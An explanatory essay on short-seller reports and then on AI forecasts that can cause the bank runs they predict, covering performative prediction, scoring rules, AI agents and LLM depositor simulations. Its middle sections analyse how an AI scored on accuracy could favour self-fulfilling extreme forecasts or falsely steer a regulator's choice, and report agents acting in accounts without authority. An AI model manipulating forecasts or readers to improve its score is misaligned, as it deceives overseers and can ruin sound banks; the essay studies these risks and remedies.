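On 24 January 2023 Hindenburg Research, an American short seller, accused India's Adani Group of manipulating share prices and committing accounting fraud. Hindenburg alleged that offshore companies linked to the founder's family secretly held shares in the group's listed companies. It also argued that shares in seven of the listed companies were so expensive that they could fall by 85 percent even if readers ignored the accusations. Adani denied wrongdoing.

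The group's main company, Adani Enterprises, was about to sell $2.5 billion of new shares. The sale opened on 27 January, and large investors took up enough shares to complete it on 31 January, though most small investors stayed away. The next day the share price fell 28 percent. The company cancelled the sale and returned the money. By the end of February, the group's listed companies had lost about $150 billion, or more than 60 percent of their market value.

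Losing the share sale hurt the company, which had planned to spend the money on new projects and on repaying debt. But the group's ports and power stations kept earning money. In March the American investment firm GQG Partners bought $1.9 billion of shares from the family, and by the middle of the month the family had repaid $2.15 billion of loans secured on its shares. A company that had to renew short-term loans every week might have failed before finding such a buyer.

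Hindenburg's forecast of an 85 percent fall was badly wrong about the main company, Adani Enterprises, whose shares regained their old price in 2024. It was nearly right about another of the seven companies, Adani Total Gas, whose shares had traded at several hundred times its annual profit. In September 2025 they were still about 80 percent below their price before the report. Panic can't easily explain a fall that lasted more than two years while sister companies recovered. The shares had probably been far too expensive, and the report may have brought forward a fall that would have happened anyway.

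In September 2025, India's market regulator, SEBI, dismissed Hindenburg's accusations that Adani companies hid loans to one another by passing them through outside firms. SEBI found that the borrowers had repaid the loans with interest, which is evidence against theft. It also found that such indirect deals didn't count as related-party transactions under the rules then in force. That finding settles whether Adani had to disclose the deals, but it leaves open whether the money moved as Hindenburg described. The decision also didn't resolve the accusation about secret offshore shareholders.

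Hindenburg earned little from its report on Adani compared with what shareholders lost. It said in July 2024 that it had made about $4.1 million through an investor's bets against Adani, and $31,000 from its own bet against Adani bonds. By then SEBI, India's securities regulator, had accused it of misleading readers and of sharing a draft with that investor before publication. Hindenburg called the accusations an attempt to intimidate it. Its founder, Nathan Anderson, announced on 15 January 2025 that he was closing the firm, and said that no particular threat had prompted the decision.

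### What usually happens after a report

Sino-Forest and Adani are famous partly because their shares fell so far. Alexander Ljungqvist and Wenlan Qian studied reports published between 2006 and 2011 on 124 companies listed in the United States for *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* (2016). The companies' shares fell roughly 8 percent on the day of the report and more than 20 percent over three months. Many of the short sellers were small, and the shares were often hard to borrow. Their own trades therefore can't explain much of the fall, and they had to persuade the companies' shareholders to sell.

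A fall in share price that lasts for months suggests that readers checked the claims and still believed them, but damage to the company could also keep the price down. Wong and Zhao found in 2017 that companies invest less and raise less money after activist short sellers target them. The reports may have hurt sound companies, or they may have stopped investors from giving more money to bad ones.

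In *Short and Distort* (2018), Mitts, a law professor at Columbia University, found a different pattern after 1,720 attacks published under invented names on Seeking Alpha, a website where investors publish articles about shares. The attacks appeared between 2010 and 2017 and targeted companies worth at least $2 billion. Mitts compared them with articles published under real names about similar companies.

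Share prices fell by about 1 percent, after adjusting for movements in the wider market, around both pseudonymous articles and those by named authors. Prices regained nearly a third of the loss between the second and fifth trading days after pseudonymous articles, but did not recover similarly after the others. Trading in put options on the targets rose around publication, and trading in call options, which gain value when a share price rises, increased during the recovery. Mitts estimated the total mispricing at $20.1 billion. He argues that some authors spread baseless rumours, trade on the reaction, and adopt a new name once readers stop trusting the old one. His analysis of writing style also suggested that authors switched names.

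Mitts couldn't see who had bought the options. He reasoned that only the author, people the author had told, and perhaps the website's staff could have known an article was coming.

Carson Block of Muddy Waters, an interested party, wrote the sharpest reply. His *Distorting the Shorts* (2022) reanalysed Mitts's data and divided the 1,720 articles into three groups.

| Articles | Number | Share price afterwards |
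|---|---|---|
| Author disclosed a short position | 359 | fell without a clear recovery |
| Other articles within ten days of an earnings announcement | 402 | fell, then recovered |
| All the rest | 959 | fell by about 0.3 percent |

Block concludes that Mitts had hardly studied short sellers, and that companies' earnings announcements produced most of the recovery. He also reports that the recovery vanishes if the minimum company value in the sample is lowered from $2 billion to $1.5 billion. Mitts told *The New York Times* that authors who disclosed no short position could be lying. Block also accuses Mitts of a conflict of interest, because he worked as a consultant for companies that short sellers had attacked.

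The earnings objection has some merit, because Mitts matched articles by company size, industry and several other features but not by how close they were to an earnings announcement. A result that depends on the exact size limit also looks fragile. But Block chose his groups after seeing the data, and an author planning to deceive readers might well publish near an earnings announcement, when share prices are already moving. Mitts's study makes manipulation by some pseudonymous authors plausible, but is weak evidence that manipulation was widespread.

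Some attacks make false claims. In July 2018 an anonymous author questioned the solvency of Farmland Partners, an American company that owns farms, and its shares fell by 39 percent in a day. The Japan Times (2022) reported that Mitts contacted the company the following month. The author admitted in 2021 that important claims in the article were wrong. Farmland Partners survived, perhaps because its lenders couldn't demand their money back overnight, as a bank's depositors can.

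### Trading around one's own forecast

An investor who buys more than 5 percent of an American company's shares usually has to disclose the stake publicly, but no similar rule applies to short sellers. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule that would make large investors report their short positions confidentially to the agency, but it has repeatedly delayed the date when reporting begins. The European Union requires investors to publish a short position once it reaches 0.5 percent of a company's shares.

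American law lets people publish a critical report and profit from it, but prohibits them from knowingly deceiving others in connection with buying or selling shares, and from manipulating prices through trades. Mitts points out that pseudonymous attacks often consist of vague opinions, and it is hard to prove that an unknown author meant to deceive. In 2020 he and other law professors asked the SEC to clarify that an author who closes a short position soon after publishing, without having disclosed that plan, may be committing fraud.

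In July 2024, prosecutors charged Andrew Left, who published research as Citron Research and often appeared on business television. On 1 June 2026, a jury in Los Angeles convicted him of a securities fraud scheme and 12 counts of securities fraud, and acquitted him of four other counts. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California said in *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market* (2026) that he made at least $21 million by moving prices with his commentary and trading against the positions he presented to the public.

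One of the prosecutors' examples was an optimistic forecast. In November 2018 Left bought call options on the chipmaker Nvidia that expired three days later. He then announced on Twitter that Citron was buying and that the shares, trading at about $144, would reach $165 before they reached $120. Within two hours he had sold everything he had bought before the tweet, while the shares traded at $150 to $151, for a profit of at least $960,000. The shares closed at $154 and were back at $144 the next day.

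Left's forecast came true. Nvidia's shares stayed above $120 that winter and passed $165 in March 2019, but his profit came from his readers' reaction on the first day. As the law firm Fenwick notes, the prosecution didn't depend on his reports being untrue, and regulators later pursued some of the companies he had criticised.

Left had published a disclaimer saying that he might trade at any time. Prosecutors argued that he should have said he would trade, because he already planned to. The judge told jurors they could consider whether this omission made his statements half-truths. Block thinks that instruction is grounds for an appeal. In Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* (2026), he argues that the judge took the idea from a case about companies' statements in official filings, and that Left owed no such duty to people on Twitter.

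The jury also filled in an old verdict form and so convicted Left of an extra charge that wasn't part of the trial. Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over ‘Unusual’ Courtroom Error* (2026) reported that he asked for a mistrial. As of late August, his sentencing was set for 31 August and he planned to appeal.

In Bloomberg Government's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers*, Yale accounting professor Frank Zhang said the verdict would scare short sellers "into silence". The risk is real, because a short seller who has to hold a position for months may not be able to afford the research that exposes a company like Sino-Forest. A short seller can also exit quickly in good faith. If a share worth $10 falls from $20 to $11 in a day, the short seller has little more to gain by waiting. Andrew Left, however, sold Nvidia at about $150 after telling readers to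 expect $165.

Other short sellers have responded by disclosing more. Muddy Waters used to warn that it intended to begin buying back "a substantial majority" of its position when it published a report, and has now added "possibly all". Readers of that warning know that Muddy Waters expects the price to fall soon, but learn little about how far it thinks the shares should eventually fall.

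## An AI forecaster whose readers can cause a run

A short seller makes money when readers believe a warning. An AI forecaster may have no money at stake, but it can still start a run if enough depositors trust it. We can calculate how much trust that takes using the 100-depositor bank from the Diamond–Dybvig model.

### Publishing 20 percent or 35 percent

Suppose an AI publishes the chance that the bank will fail, and every depositor reads it. As before, 25 depositors need their money whatever happens. Each of the other 75 withdraws if the published chance is above a personal limit. These limits average 30 percent with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so about two thirds of them lie between 20 and 40 percent. Unrelated events, such as a holiday, also raise or lower total withdrawals, with a standard deviation of 8.

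Count the bank as failed if withdrawals pass Diamond's tipping point of 56.25. If the AI publishes $p$ percent, the expected number of withdrawals $W$ and the true risk of failure $R$ are

$$W(p) = 25 + 75\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{p-30}{10}\right), \qquad R(p) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{W(p)-56.25}{8}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a weaker bank, whose assets will pay 1.6 instead of 2 and whose tipping point is therefore about 42 withdrawals.

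| Published chance of failure | Expected withdrawals | True risk, sound bank | True risk, weaker bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | under 0.01% | 2% |
| 10% | 27 | 0.01% | 3% |
| 20% | 37 | 0.8% | 28% |
| 26% | 51 | 25% | 87% |
| 30% | 63 | 78% | 99.5% |
| 35% | 77 | 99.5% | almost 100% |
| 100% | 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

At the sound bank, a forecast of 20 percent is a false alarm that does little harm, but a forecast of 35 percent makes failure almost certain. A forecast matches the risk it produces only at about 0, 26 and 100 percent. The middle value is unstable because each extra point published near 26 percent adds about 11 points to the true risk. If the AI starts at 25 percent and keeps revising its forecast to match the resulting risk, the forecast falls to about 16 percent and then almost to 0. If it starts at 27 percent, the forecast rises to 37 and then almost to 100.

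If nobody published a forecast, the sound bank would have about a one in 20,000 chance of failing. If everyone trusted an AI that published a 100 percent chance of failure, depositors would run and the forecast would come true because it had been published. In another country with an identical bank, where everyone trusted an AI that published 0 percent, the bank would almost certainly survive. Both AIs would get nearly perfect scores for accuracy, even though the first had ruined a sound bank.

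The limits are invented, but the danger depends much less on their exact values than on how many people follow the forecast. If only a third of the patient depositors read it and the rest leave their money in the bank, even a forecast of 100 percent raises the true risk to only 22 percent, and the only consistent forecast is close to 0. If half of them read it, a forecast of 78 percent is also consistent.

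### What a good record can't show

Computer scientists use the term "performative prediction" for prediction that affects what it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain in their survey that machine learning traditionally assumed that a model has no effect on the data it is fitted to. A model that does affect its data can reduce its errors either by learning existing patterns better or by steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

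A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on that data doesn't change it. In the bank example, an AI that always publishes a 100 percent chance of failure is stable, because every bank it writes about fails. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data never give a reason to change the model, even if a very different one would do as well or better.

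Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) showed in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that if the AI always gives the same forecast for the same facts, a researcher generally cannot use its past forecasts to find out whether it caused the failures. If it publishes 35 percent for every bank with thin capital, and those banks fail, the researcher has no similar bank with a different forecast to compare them with.

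Adding some randomness to the forecasts would solve this, but it would mean publishing 35 percent about some banks that could have had 20. If the AI publishes only broad grades, another method works without randomness. Banks just above and just below the line between two grades are nearly identical, so a large difference in their failure rates probably comes from the grade. Both methods require a record of the forecasts. The analysis also assumes that a forecast affects only the bank it is about, but runs often spread to other banks.

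An experiment shows how a forecaster can seem to improve without changing. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, let people take either Box B alone or both Box B and Box A, which always held $1. Box B held $3 if an "AI" had predicted that the person would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. In one study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result after each. The "AI" was a fixed rule that always predicted the same choice for the same person, yet its accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent.

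The rise came mainly from people for whom the rule always predicted taking both boxes. Box B was always empty for them, so more of them learned to take the dollar in Box A too, which made the prediction correct. Ordinary learning can explain much of this, and the payoffs were unusual. But anyone who saw only the record would have concluded that the AI was getting better at predicting people's choices.

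### What scoring on accuracy rewards

Developers can train or pay a forecaster with a scoring rule, a formula that compares each forecast with what happened. A common rule counts a failure as 1 and survival as 0, then averages the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes, so a lower score is better. This rule is strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster that can't affect the event does best, on average, by reporting the probability it actually believes.

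In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) studied forecasts that affect the events they predict. In one version, an event has probability $p$ if nobody publishes a forecast, and publishing a forecast $\hat p$ changes this to $\alpha \hat p + (1-\alpha)p$. Publishing $p$ leaves the probability at $p$, so the honest forecast is still correct after publication. But Chan proved that no strictly proper scoring rule gives this forecast the best score unless $p$ is 0, one half or 1.

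With the squared-difference rule and $\alpha = 0.25$, the best-scoring forecast is 0.2 when $p$ is 0.3, and 0.8 when $p$ is 0.7. The forecaster gives up a little accuracy to make the event more predictable. If extreme forecasts instead push the probability towards one half, for example because a favourite's supporters stay at home, the best-scoring forecasts are less extreme than the true probability.

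Chan proposes paying the forecaster a flat fee and fining it if an audit finds a misreport, so that it does best by reporting honestly. But in Chan's formula, a fine becomes more likely the further the forecast is from the true probability, and an auditor may not be able to judge that distance. It is also unclear what would count as a fine for an algorithm.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, allow readers to react in any way. One of their examples is a newspaper's AI that predicts a bank run. If it publishes $p$, the true probability is

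$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9),$$

so the consistent forecasts are 10, 60 and 90 percent. Under the squared-difference rule, forecasts of 10 and 90 percent both have an average penalty of 0.09. Publishing 100 percent has a penalty of only 0.054, the lowest possible, although the true chance of a run is then 94.6 percent. The best-scoring forecast is therefore inaccurate, and it also brings a run to a bank that could have had a 10 percent risk.

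The same problem arises with other scoring rules. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if readers' reactions vary smoothly and fairly randomly from case to case, the best-scoring forecast is almost never consistent unless it gives some outcome a probability of 100%. For yes-or-no questions, they found scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to consistent. But these rules have to penalise the same error far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, and they still favour either the highest or the lowest consistent forecast. With three or more outcomes, such as survival, takeover and failure, no strictly proper rule can bring the forecast arbitrarily close to consistent. It will still be close if it has little influence on events, but the gap can grow as that influence does.

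An AI scored on accuracy would have a reason to favour extreme forecasts, even if it were restricted to consistent ones. At the weaker bank in the table, the calm consistent forecast is a 2 percent chance of failure, with an average penalty of about 0.02. The forecast of collapse has a penalty of almost zero, because the run it causes makes failure nearly certain.

These results describe an ideal forecaster that knows how its readers will react and chooses the forecast that scores best. They don't show that any existing AI does this. Training on past events can't directly reward an AI for influencing them, because they have already happened. Oesterheld and colleagues also describe training methods that treat each outcome as fixed when they adjust the forecast. These methods can lead to a consistent forecast, and which one depends on where they start.

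*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways the problem could still arise. An AI might compare possible forecasts by the score it expects from each, or it might learn from past data to score well and then carry this over to situations it can influence. Competition could also cause the problem without any intention on the AI's part. If customers keep choosing the forecaster with the best record, they will favour one whose forecasts come true because people believe them.

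### Compared with a newspaper, a rating agency and a short seller

A newspaper's story reaches its readers at once, and a rating agency's downgrade reaches nearly every large lender. An AI could reach both audiences and answer questions about thousands of banks that neither a newspaper nor an agency covers. But people don't always give an AI's forecast more weight than a person's. In another of Naito and Shirado's studies, 303 people read imaginary situations in which a prediction could lead them to give up a guaranteed gain. They gave it up in 10.6 percent of cases without a prediction, 26.7 percent with an AI's prediction and 36.6 percent with a human expert's.

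A larger difference is that an AI's readers share its errors. Suppose estimates of the sound bank's risk average 10 percent and are typically off by 10 points. If each patient depositor consults a different analyst, and the analysts' errors are independent, about six depositors will get an estimate above their limit and leave. The bank's risk of failing stays below 0.1 percent. If they all consult one AI that is exactly as accurate as each analyst, they all get the same error. Usually nothing happens, but sometimes the estimate is above 30 percent and nearly everyone hears it, so the bank's risk of failing is about 4 percent.

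A newspaper can have this problem too if other papers copy its story, and rating agencies often make the same mistakes as one another. But people can usually tell when two papers cite the same source, whereas they may not know that two AI products run on the same model.

Forecasters' motives also differ. A short seller profits if the share price falls, and readers who know about the position can allow for this. Rating agencies depend on fees and their reputations. An AI scored on accuracy has no stake in whether the bank fails, which may make readers trust it more. But it could have an incentive to make the outcome predictable, which a disclosure of share ownership wouldn't reveal.

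Unlike the other three, an AI also usually answers people one at a time. A gloomy answer works like a public signal only if the depositor thinks many others have received it too. That is easy to believe if most people in a town use the same assistant and the bank is in the news.

Nechepurenko similarly argues that a prediction market's price changes behaviour only once it is common knowledge. Depositors can gain common knowledge of an AI's estimate through private conversations with it, for instance by asking what it tells other people. If it truthfully replies that everyone gets the same estimate, its private answer becomes almost as public as a headline. Varying the answers at random would make it harder for depositors to coordinate on them, but some people would get worse answers than the AI could have given.

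### Forecasts that depend on what readers do

One remedy is to forecast what will happen for each way that readers might respond. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Suppose a forecast of many cases leads the government to impose distancing, which prevents them, while a forecast of few cases leads it to do nothing, so many people are infected. Both forecasts are then wrong, but a forecast of "many cases without distancing, few with it" is right whatever the government does. They proved that a correct forecast of this kind always exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response it names, and nothing else affects both the response and the outcome.

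The equivalent for the bank is "The bank will fail if more than 56 people withdraw, and otherwise it will survive". This is true whatever depositors do, but it omits what they most need to know, which is what the others will do. Some might also take it as a warning and withdraw.

The forecast is more useful to a regulator, who can choose the response. But a forecaster scored on accuracy has a reason to influence that choice. In an example adapted from Hudson's paper, one rescue plan has a 50 percent chance of saving a bank and another has a 25 percent chance. If the forecaster falsely puts the first plan's chance at 20 percent, the regulator picks the second, and the forecaster gets a better score on average because the result is easier to predict.

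Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and score each by how much more accurate it is than the others. A more predictable outcome then helps all of them equally, so none gains by steering the regulator. The proof assumes that they all have access to the true probabilities. If they are copies of one model, they will share its mistakes, and comparing their forecasts won't reveal those mistakes.

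Boeken and colleagues suggest another way to stop rewarding predictability. They would score the gap between the forecast and the true probability instead of comparing the forecast with a single outcome. Self-fulfilling forecasts of calm and of collapse would then both get a perfect score. Estimating the gap without bias for a yes-or-no event also takes at least two independent outcomes, which one bank can't provide because it fails only once.

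### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed hiding a small, random share of an AI's answers and scoring only those. An automatic system later compares each hidden answer with what happened. Since the AI isn't scored on answers that people read, it can't improve its score by influencing readers. Its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody saw the answer.

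The drawback is that the answers people do read can be wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When people saw a prediction, the profit became 70 percent of what it would have been plus 60 percent of the prediction. So if the AI correctly predicted that a company would earn 6 with the prediction unread, the company earned 7.8 once people read it. A prediction of 10.5 would have come true when read.

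An unread forecast, which gives the chance that a bank would fail if nobody read the forecast, works well for the sound bank. It is close to 0, and publishing it keeps depositors calm. But for a bank with doubtful loans, the unread forecast might be 30 percent. Publishing that number leads half of the patient depositors to withdraw, which pushes expected withdrawals past the tipping point. An honest forecast can therefore still cause a run, even though the method removes the incentive to manipulate readers.

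Scoring the AI only on hidden answers is also easy to undermine. If people ask a second AI whenever the first one's answer is hidden, the first can take that into account, and it no longer predicts a world without forecasts. Because bank failures are rare, scoring only a few hidden answers would also give the AI very little to learn from.

### Delay and silence

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when people ask an AI about future risks, they want warnings that help stop the predicted events from happening. Whether a warning about a bank helps prevent its failure depends on who reads it first. A regulator can arrange a loan or a takeover, but a depositor can only withdraw money. An AI could therefore tell the regulator first and publish the warning later, much as European rating agencies wait to publish ratings until markets have closed for the weekend.

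Delay also has drawbacks. Anyone who learns of the warning early can withdraw before the others. If depositors know that the regulator gets such warnings, they will take a visit from its staff as a warning sign. And if the regulator can't or won't help, people only hear the bad news later.

An AI could instead refuse to say anything about a bank in danger, but people can draw conclusions from a refusal. Suppose it covers 100 banks, of which 95 have a 1 percent chance of failing and 5 have a 30 percent chance. If it refuses to answer only about those 5, anyone who knows the rule can work out that each has a 30 percent risk. If it also refuses to answer about 12 sound banks chosen at random, the average risk among the 17 is about 9.5 percent, too low to start a run at the bank in the example. But the 12 sound banks then look far riskier than they are, and depositors at the 5 weak ones lose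 a warning. If it refuses to answer about all 100 banks, its refusals don't cast suspicion on any particular bank, but nobody gets any information.

### Choosing the less harmful forecast

When a forecast of either a 0 or a 100 percent chance of a run would come true if published, the AI could publish 0. This isn't a lie, since the forecast is right once people have read it. At the sound bank the choice is easy, because a run would make depositors worse off without giving them any accurate information about the bank's loans.

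The AI doesn't always have this choice. If the bank's assets will pay only about 1.41, withdrawals by the 25 people who need their money are enough to bring it to the tipping point. Its true risk is then about 50 percent if the AI publishes 0 percent, and the only consistent forecast is close to 100 percent. Publishing a reassuring number would hide the danger from people who could still get their money out.

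The weaker bank is the hardest case. Publishing a forecast of 2 percent is accurate and keeps the bank open, but it also keeps people's money in a bank whose assets will pay less than they expected. A run would hurt most of these depositors more, yet it might stop the managers from taking further risks with new deposits. The forecaster can't use accuracy to decide how to weigh these people's interests against each other. Central banks and deposit insurers make such decisions under laws that limit their powers and hold them accountable. A company that programmed its AI to choose the calmer forecast would be making banking policy without being bound by those laws.

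Developers could build the preference into the score by using one of the scoring rules Oesterheld and colleagues describe that favour whichever consistent forecast makes a chosen outcome most likely, and choosing the bank's survival as the outcome. Depositors might learn that the AI publishes a low number whenever a low number could come true, but they would still have reason to believe it, because its low forecasts would keep proving right. If it also published low numbers about banks that then failed, depositors would start to withdraw their money at lower published risks, and a forecast of 10 percent could have the same effect as 35 percent does in the example.

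## AI agents, AI advice and financial stability

In the examples so far, an AI publishes a forecast and people decide what to do with their money. An AI agent, a program that acts on someone's behalf, could both read the forecast and move the money. Bankers and regulators said publicly in 2026 that this worried them, but most of what they described hasn't happened, and most of the research consists of models and simulations.

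### What banks have seen so far

On 16 November 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, gave a speech in Milan titled *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*. He said major banks had found AI agents trying to act in retail customers' accounts without verifiable authority from the customer. He also said traders did not yet widely use generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, to trade autonomously, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

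Such an agent may be working for the customer or for a thief, and the bank can't easily tell which. Pape (2026) reported in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* that two speakers at a banking conference in June said banks' fraud and identity controls weren't designed for software acting as the customer. For now this probably slows agents down, since banks have good reason to block agents they can't verify.

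### Fears of a run that takes minutes

Barr also warned that if traders rely on a few AI models with overlapping training data, they may all react to news in the same way, and a flaw in one model could disrupt a whole market. He said agents that watch for signs of trouble could move deposits without waiting for their owners, which might shorten a bank run to minutes, the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 reported in *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026). Silicon Valley Bank's depositors took a day to withdraw $42 billion, and a run that lasted minutes would leave no time to arrange a loan or a guarantee.

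Barr wanted banks to check that a customer had agreed to each action, and he wanted technical limits on what AI agents can do. Both measures would slow down bank runs as well as theft.

About 87 percent of the people the Federal Reserve consulted for its latest report on financial stability named AI as a salient risk, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). We can infer little about bank runs from that figure, because these people were also worried about cyberattacks, complicated loans to AI companies and a fall in share prices if AI profits disappoint.

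### Better interest or a bank run

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, published a note on 27 September called *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?* American checking accounts paid an average of 0.1 percent interest, while other accounts paid between 3.3 and 5 percent. Slok expected that AI assistants such as Meta's Muse could soon move households' idle cash to the higher-paying accounts automatically. If every household used such an assistant, banks might lose the cheap deposits they lend out.

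Ebrahim Poonawala, an analyst at Bank of America, similarly argued that a chatbot can only tell customers that they earn too little interest, but an agent can find the idle money, compare rates and make the transfer. The week before Slok's note, shares in JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo each fell by about 3 percent in one day. *“智能体银行挤兑”要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese news service 智通财经, attributed the falls to worry about agents moving customers' money.

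Experts who spoke to the trade newspaper American Banker thought such a run was possible but unlikely any time soon, because of technical hurdles and depositors' habit of leaving their money where it is (Crosman, 2026, *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*). A day later in the same newspaper, Vigna (2026) agreed that Slok might be premature, but "not that premature" (*Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up*).

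Slok isn't describing a bank run in Diamond and Dybvig's sense. Someone who moves $10,000 from an account paying 0.1 percent to one paying 4 percent earns $400 a year instead of $10, whether or not anyone else moves. There is no strategic complementarity and so no tipping point, and the old bank can keep the customer by paying more. Most of the money would also stay in the banking system, as Beliūnas (2026) argues in *The Agentic Bank Run is coming for banking's cheapest money*, so agents threaten banks' profits long before they threaten deposits.

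Banks could still lose a lot of profit. A bank with $100 billion in checking accounts at 0.1 percent interest pays its customers $100 million a year. If half of that money starts to earn 4 percent, the bank's annual interest cost rises to $2.05 billion.

For some banks, this could turn into a run. In the earlier example based on Silicon Valley Bank's bonds, a bank that paid 100 for a bond earns 1 a year on it if depositors accept 0.5 percent interest, but would lose 2.5 a year if they insisted on 4 percent. Depositors who only want better interest can therefore make the bank insolvent, which gives the others a reason to run. A bank whose loans pay current rates is in much less danger.

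Agents could also make runs rarer. American deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so an agent could spread a company's $2 million over eight banks to insure all of it, leaving the company little reason to join a run on any of them.

### A model of AI and crises

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) presents the most developed theory. It uses a global game, like Morris and Shin's model of currency attacks, in which investors, some of them people and some AI agents, each decide whether to run or stay. A crisis follows if the share who get their money out exceeds the strength of the financial system, $\theta$. Staying costs $c$, and it pays $b$ if there is no crisis.

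AI may judge the financial system's strength more accurately than people do. That would not move the threshold for a crisis, but it would make behaviour more uniform, with almost everyone running when the system's strength is just below the threshold and almost nobody running when it is just above.

AI systems also tend to learn from the same data, so traders who rely on them share more of their information. This shared information works like a public signal and can bring back multiple equilibria, though better private analysis can offset the effect. In the earlier example from Morris and Shin's model, a shared AI that cut the typical public error from 0.25 to 0.15 would make several equilibria possible. If AI also improved each trader's own research enough to cut the typical private error from 0.1 to 0.03, there would again be only one.

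The third effect is speed. Suppose a person who tries to get out succeeds with probability $p$, while an AI agent always succeeds. If AI agents make up a fraction $\mu$ of investors, a crisis happens whenever the system's strength is below

$$\theta^* = \frac{c}{b}\,\bigl[(1-\mu)\,p + \mu\bigr].$$

With $c/b = 0.5$ and $p = 0.6$, the threshold is 0.3 if all investors are people, 0.4 if half are AI agents and 0.5 if all are. A system with a strength of 0.35 would survive in the first case and fail in the other two.

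The formula depends only on $p$, investors' average chance of getting out in time, so anything that speeds people up has the same effect. If phone apps already let everyone leave in time, $p$ is 1 and AI agents change nothing. By this argument, agents should increase the danger least in places like Silicon Valley, where depositors were already fast, and most among savers who would otherwise take days to react.

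Danielsson and Uthemann also expect AI to be least reliable in crises, when it matters most, because crises are rare and each has unique features. They suggest that authorities build their own AI systems, connect them directly to those of private firms, and set up lending facilities that start automatically in a crisis. Such a facility would resemble the kind of lender of last resort that Diamond and Dybvig's model supports, one that doesn't decide case by case, but it would have to lend without anyone checking whether the borrower is solvent.

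A forecast of inflation could also fulfil itself, though less visibly. In *AI-based forecasting and market expectations*, Beretta, Dianova and colleagues (2025) offer a conceptual model of how widely available AI could shape expectations of monetary policy, and discuss eight strategies for central banks. Their model does not measure this effect, but an invented example shows how it could work. Suppose that firms and unions all consult one AI before they set prices and wages, and that a forecast of $f$ percent inflation produces inflation of $0.4 + 0.8f$ percent. Only a forecast of 2 percent would then be exactly right. If the AI mistakenly forecasts 4 percent, inflation reaches 3.6 percent, so the forecast seems nearly right even though it caused the extra 1.6 percentage points. The central bank could prevent this by raising interest rates, but that would weaken the economy.

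### Language models as depositors

Researchers have begun to study bank runs by using language models to simulate depositors. In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Rajan and Ruaño (2026) used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to simulate the customers of Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and a safer regional bank in March 2023. Each simulated depositor saw the bank's condition, the previous round's withdrawals and messages from other depositors in a network based on Twitter data. In the main simulation, 81.3 percent of uninsured depositors and 34.5 percent of insured ones chose to withdraw. Silicon Valley Bank failed first, then First Republic, and the regional bank survived.

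The order in which the banks failed is weak evidence, because Rajan and Ruaño scripted part of the bad news and assumed that it would take smaller withdrawals for regulators to close Silicon Valley Bank than to close the other two banks. Their result on contagion is more useful. They varied how strongly bad news about Silicon Valley Bank affected First Republic's depositors. First Republic usually survived when this strength was below about 0.10 and usually failed when it was higher. The Twitter data implied a strength of about 0.30.

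They also compared the model with people in a laboratory experiment, who chose between a fragile bank with a high return and a safer one with a lower return, then decided whether to withdraw early. As the fragile bank became more vulnerable, the model's choices moved in the same direction as people's but varied less.

Runs could be more sudden if depositors' limits varied less. In the earlier example of an AI that publishes a bank's chance of failing, a forecast of 28 percent produces a 52 percent risk of failure. If the standard deviation of depositors' limits were 2 points instead of 10, the same forecast would produce a risk below 1 percent, but a forecast of 32 percent would make failure almost certain. Mild warnings would be less dangerous to the bank, but it would have almost no notice before a run.

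Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) tested seven newer models in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*. In each trial, the same model ran all fifteen depositors, who could withdraw from a bank in any of twelve rounds. They knew the bank's condition in the previous round but couldn't communicate. The bank could repay everyone if they stayed, but it failed in 27 of 35 trials. Fu and colleagues then let the bank pay depositors to promise to stay, let it ask for the promise without paying, or let depositors form a coalition whose members had to give notice before leaving.

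| Arrangement | Banks that survived, out of 35 | Models whose bank always failed, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| No promises | 8 | 4 |
| Promises that the bank pays for | 19 | 2 |
| Unpaid promises to the bank | 25 | 0 |
| Coalition of depositors | 26 | 1 |

Paying for promises helped least, partly because the payments added to what the bank owed. The other arrangements probably worked because depositors could see that some of the money was locked in.

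The outcome depended heavily on the choice of model. With no promises, DeepSeek's depositors kept the bank open in all five trials, while the bank failed in every trial with either GPT model. A real bank whose customers used different agents might do better or worse than the banks in these trials.

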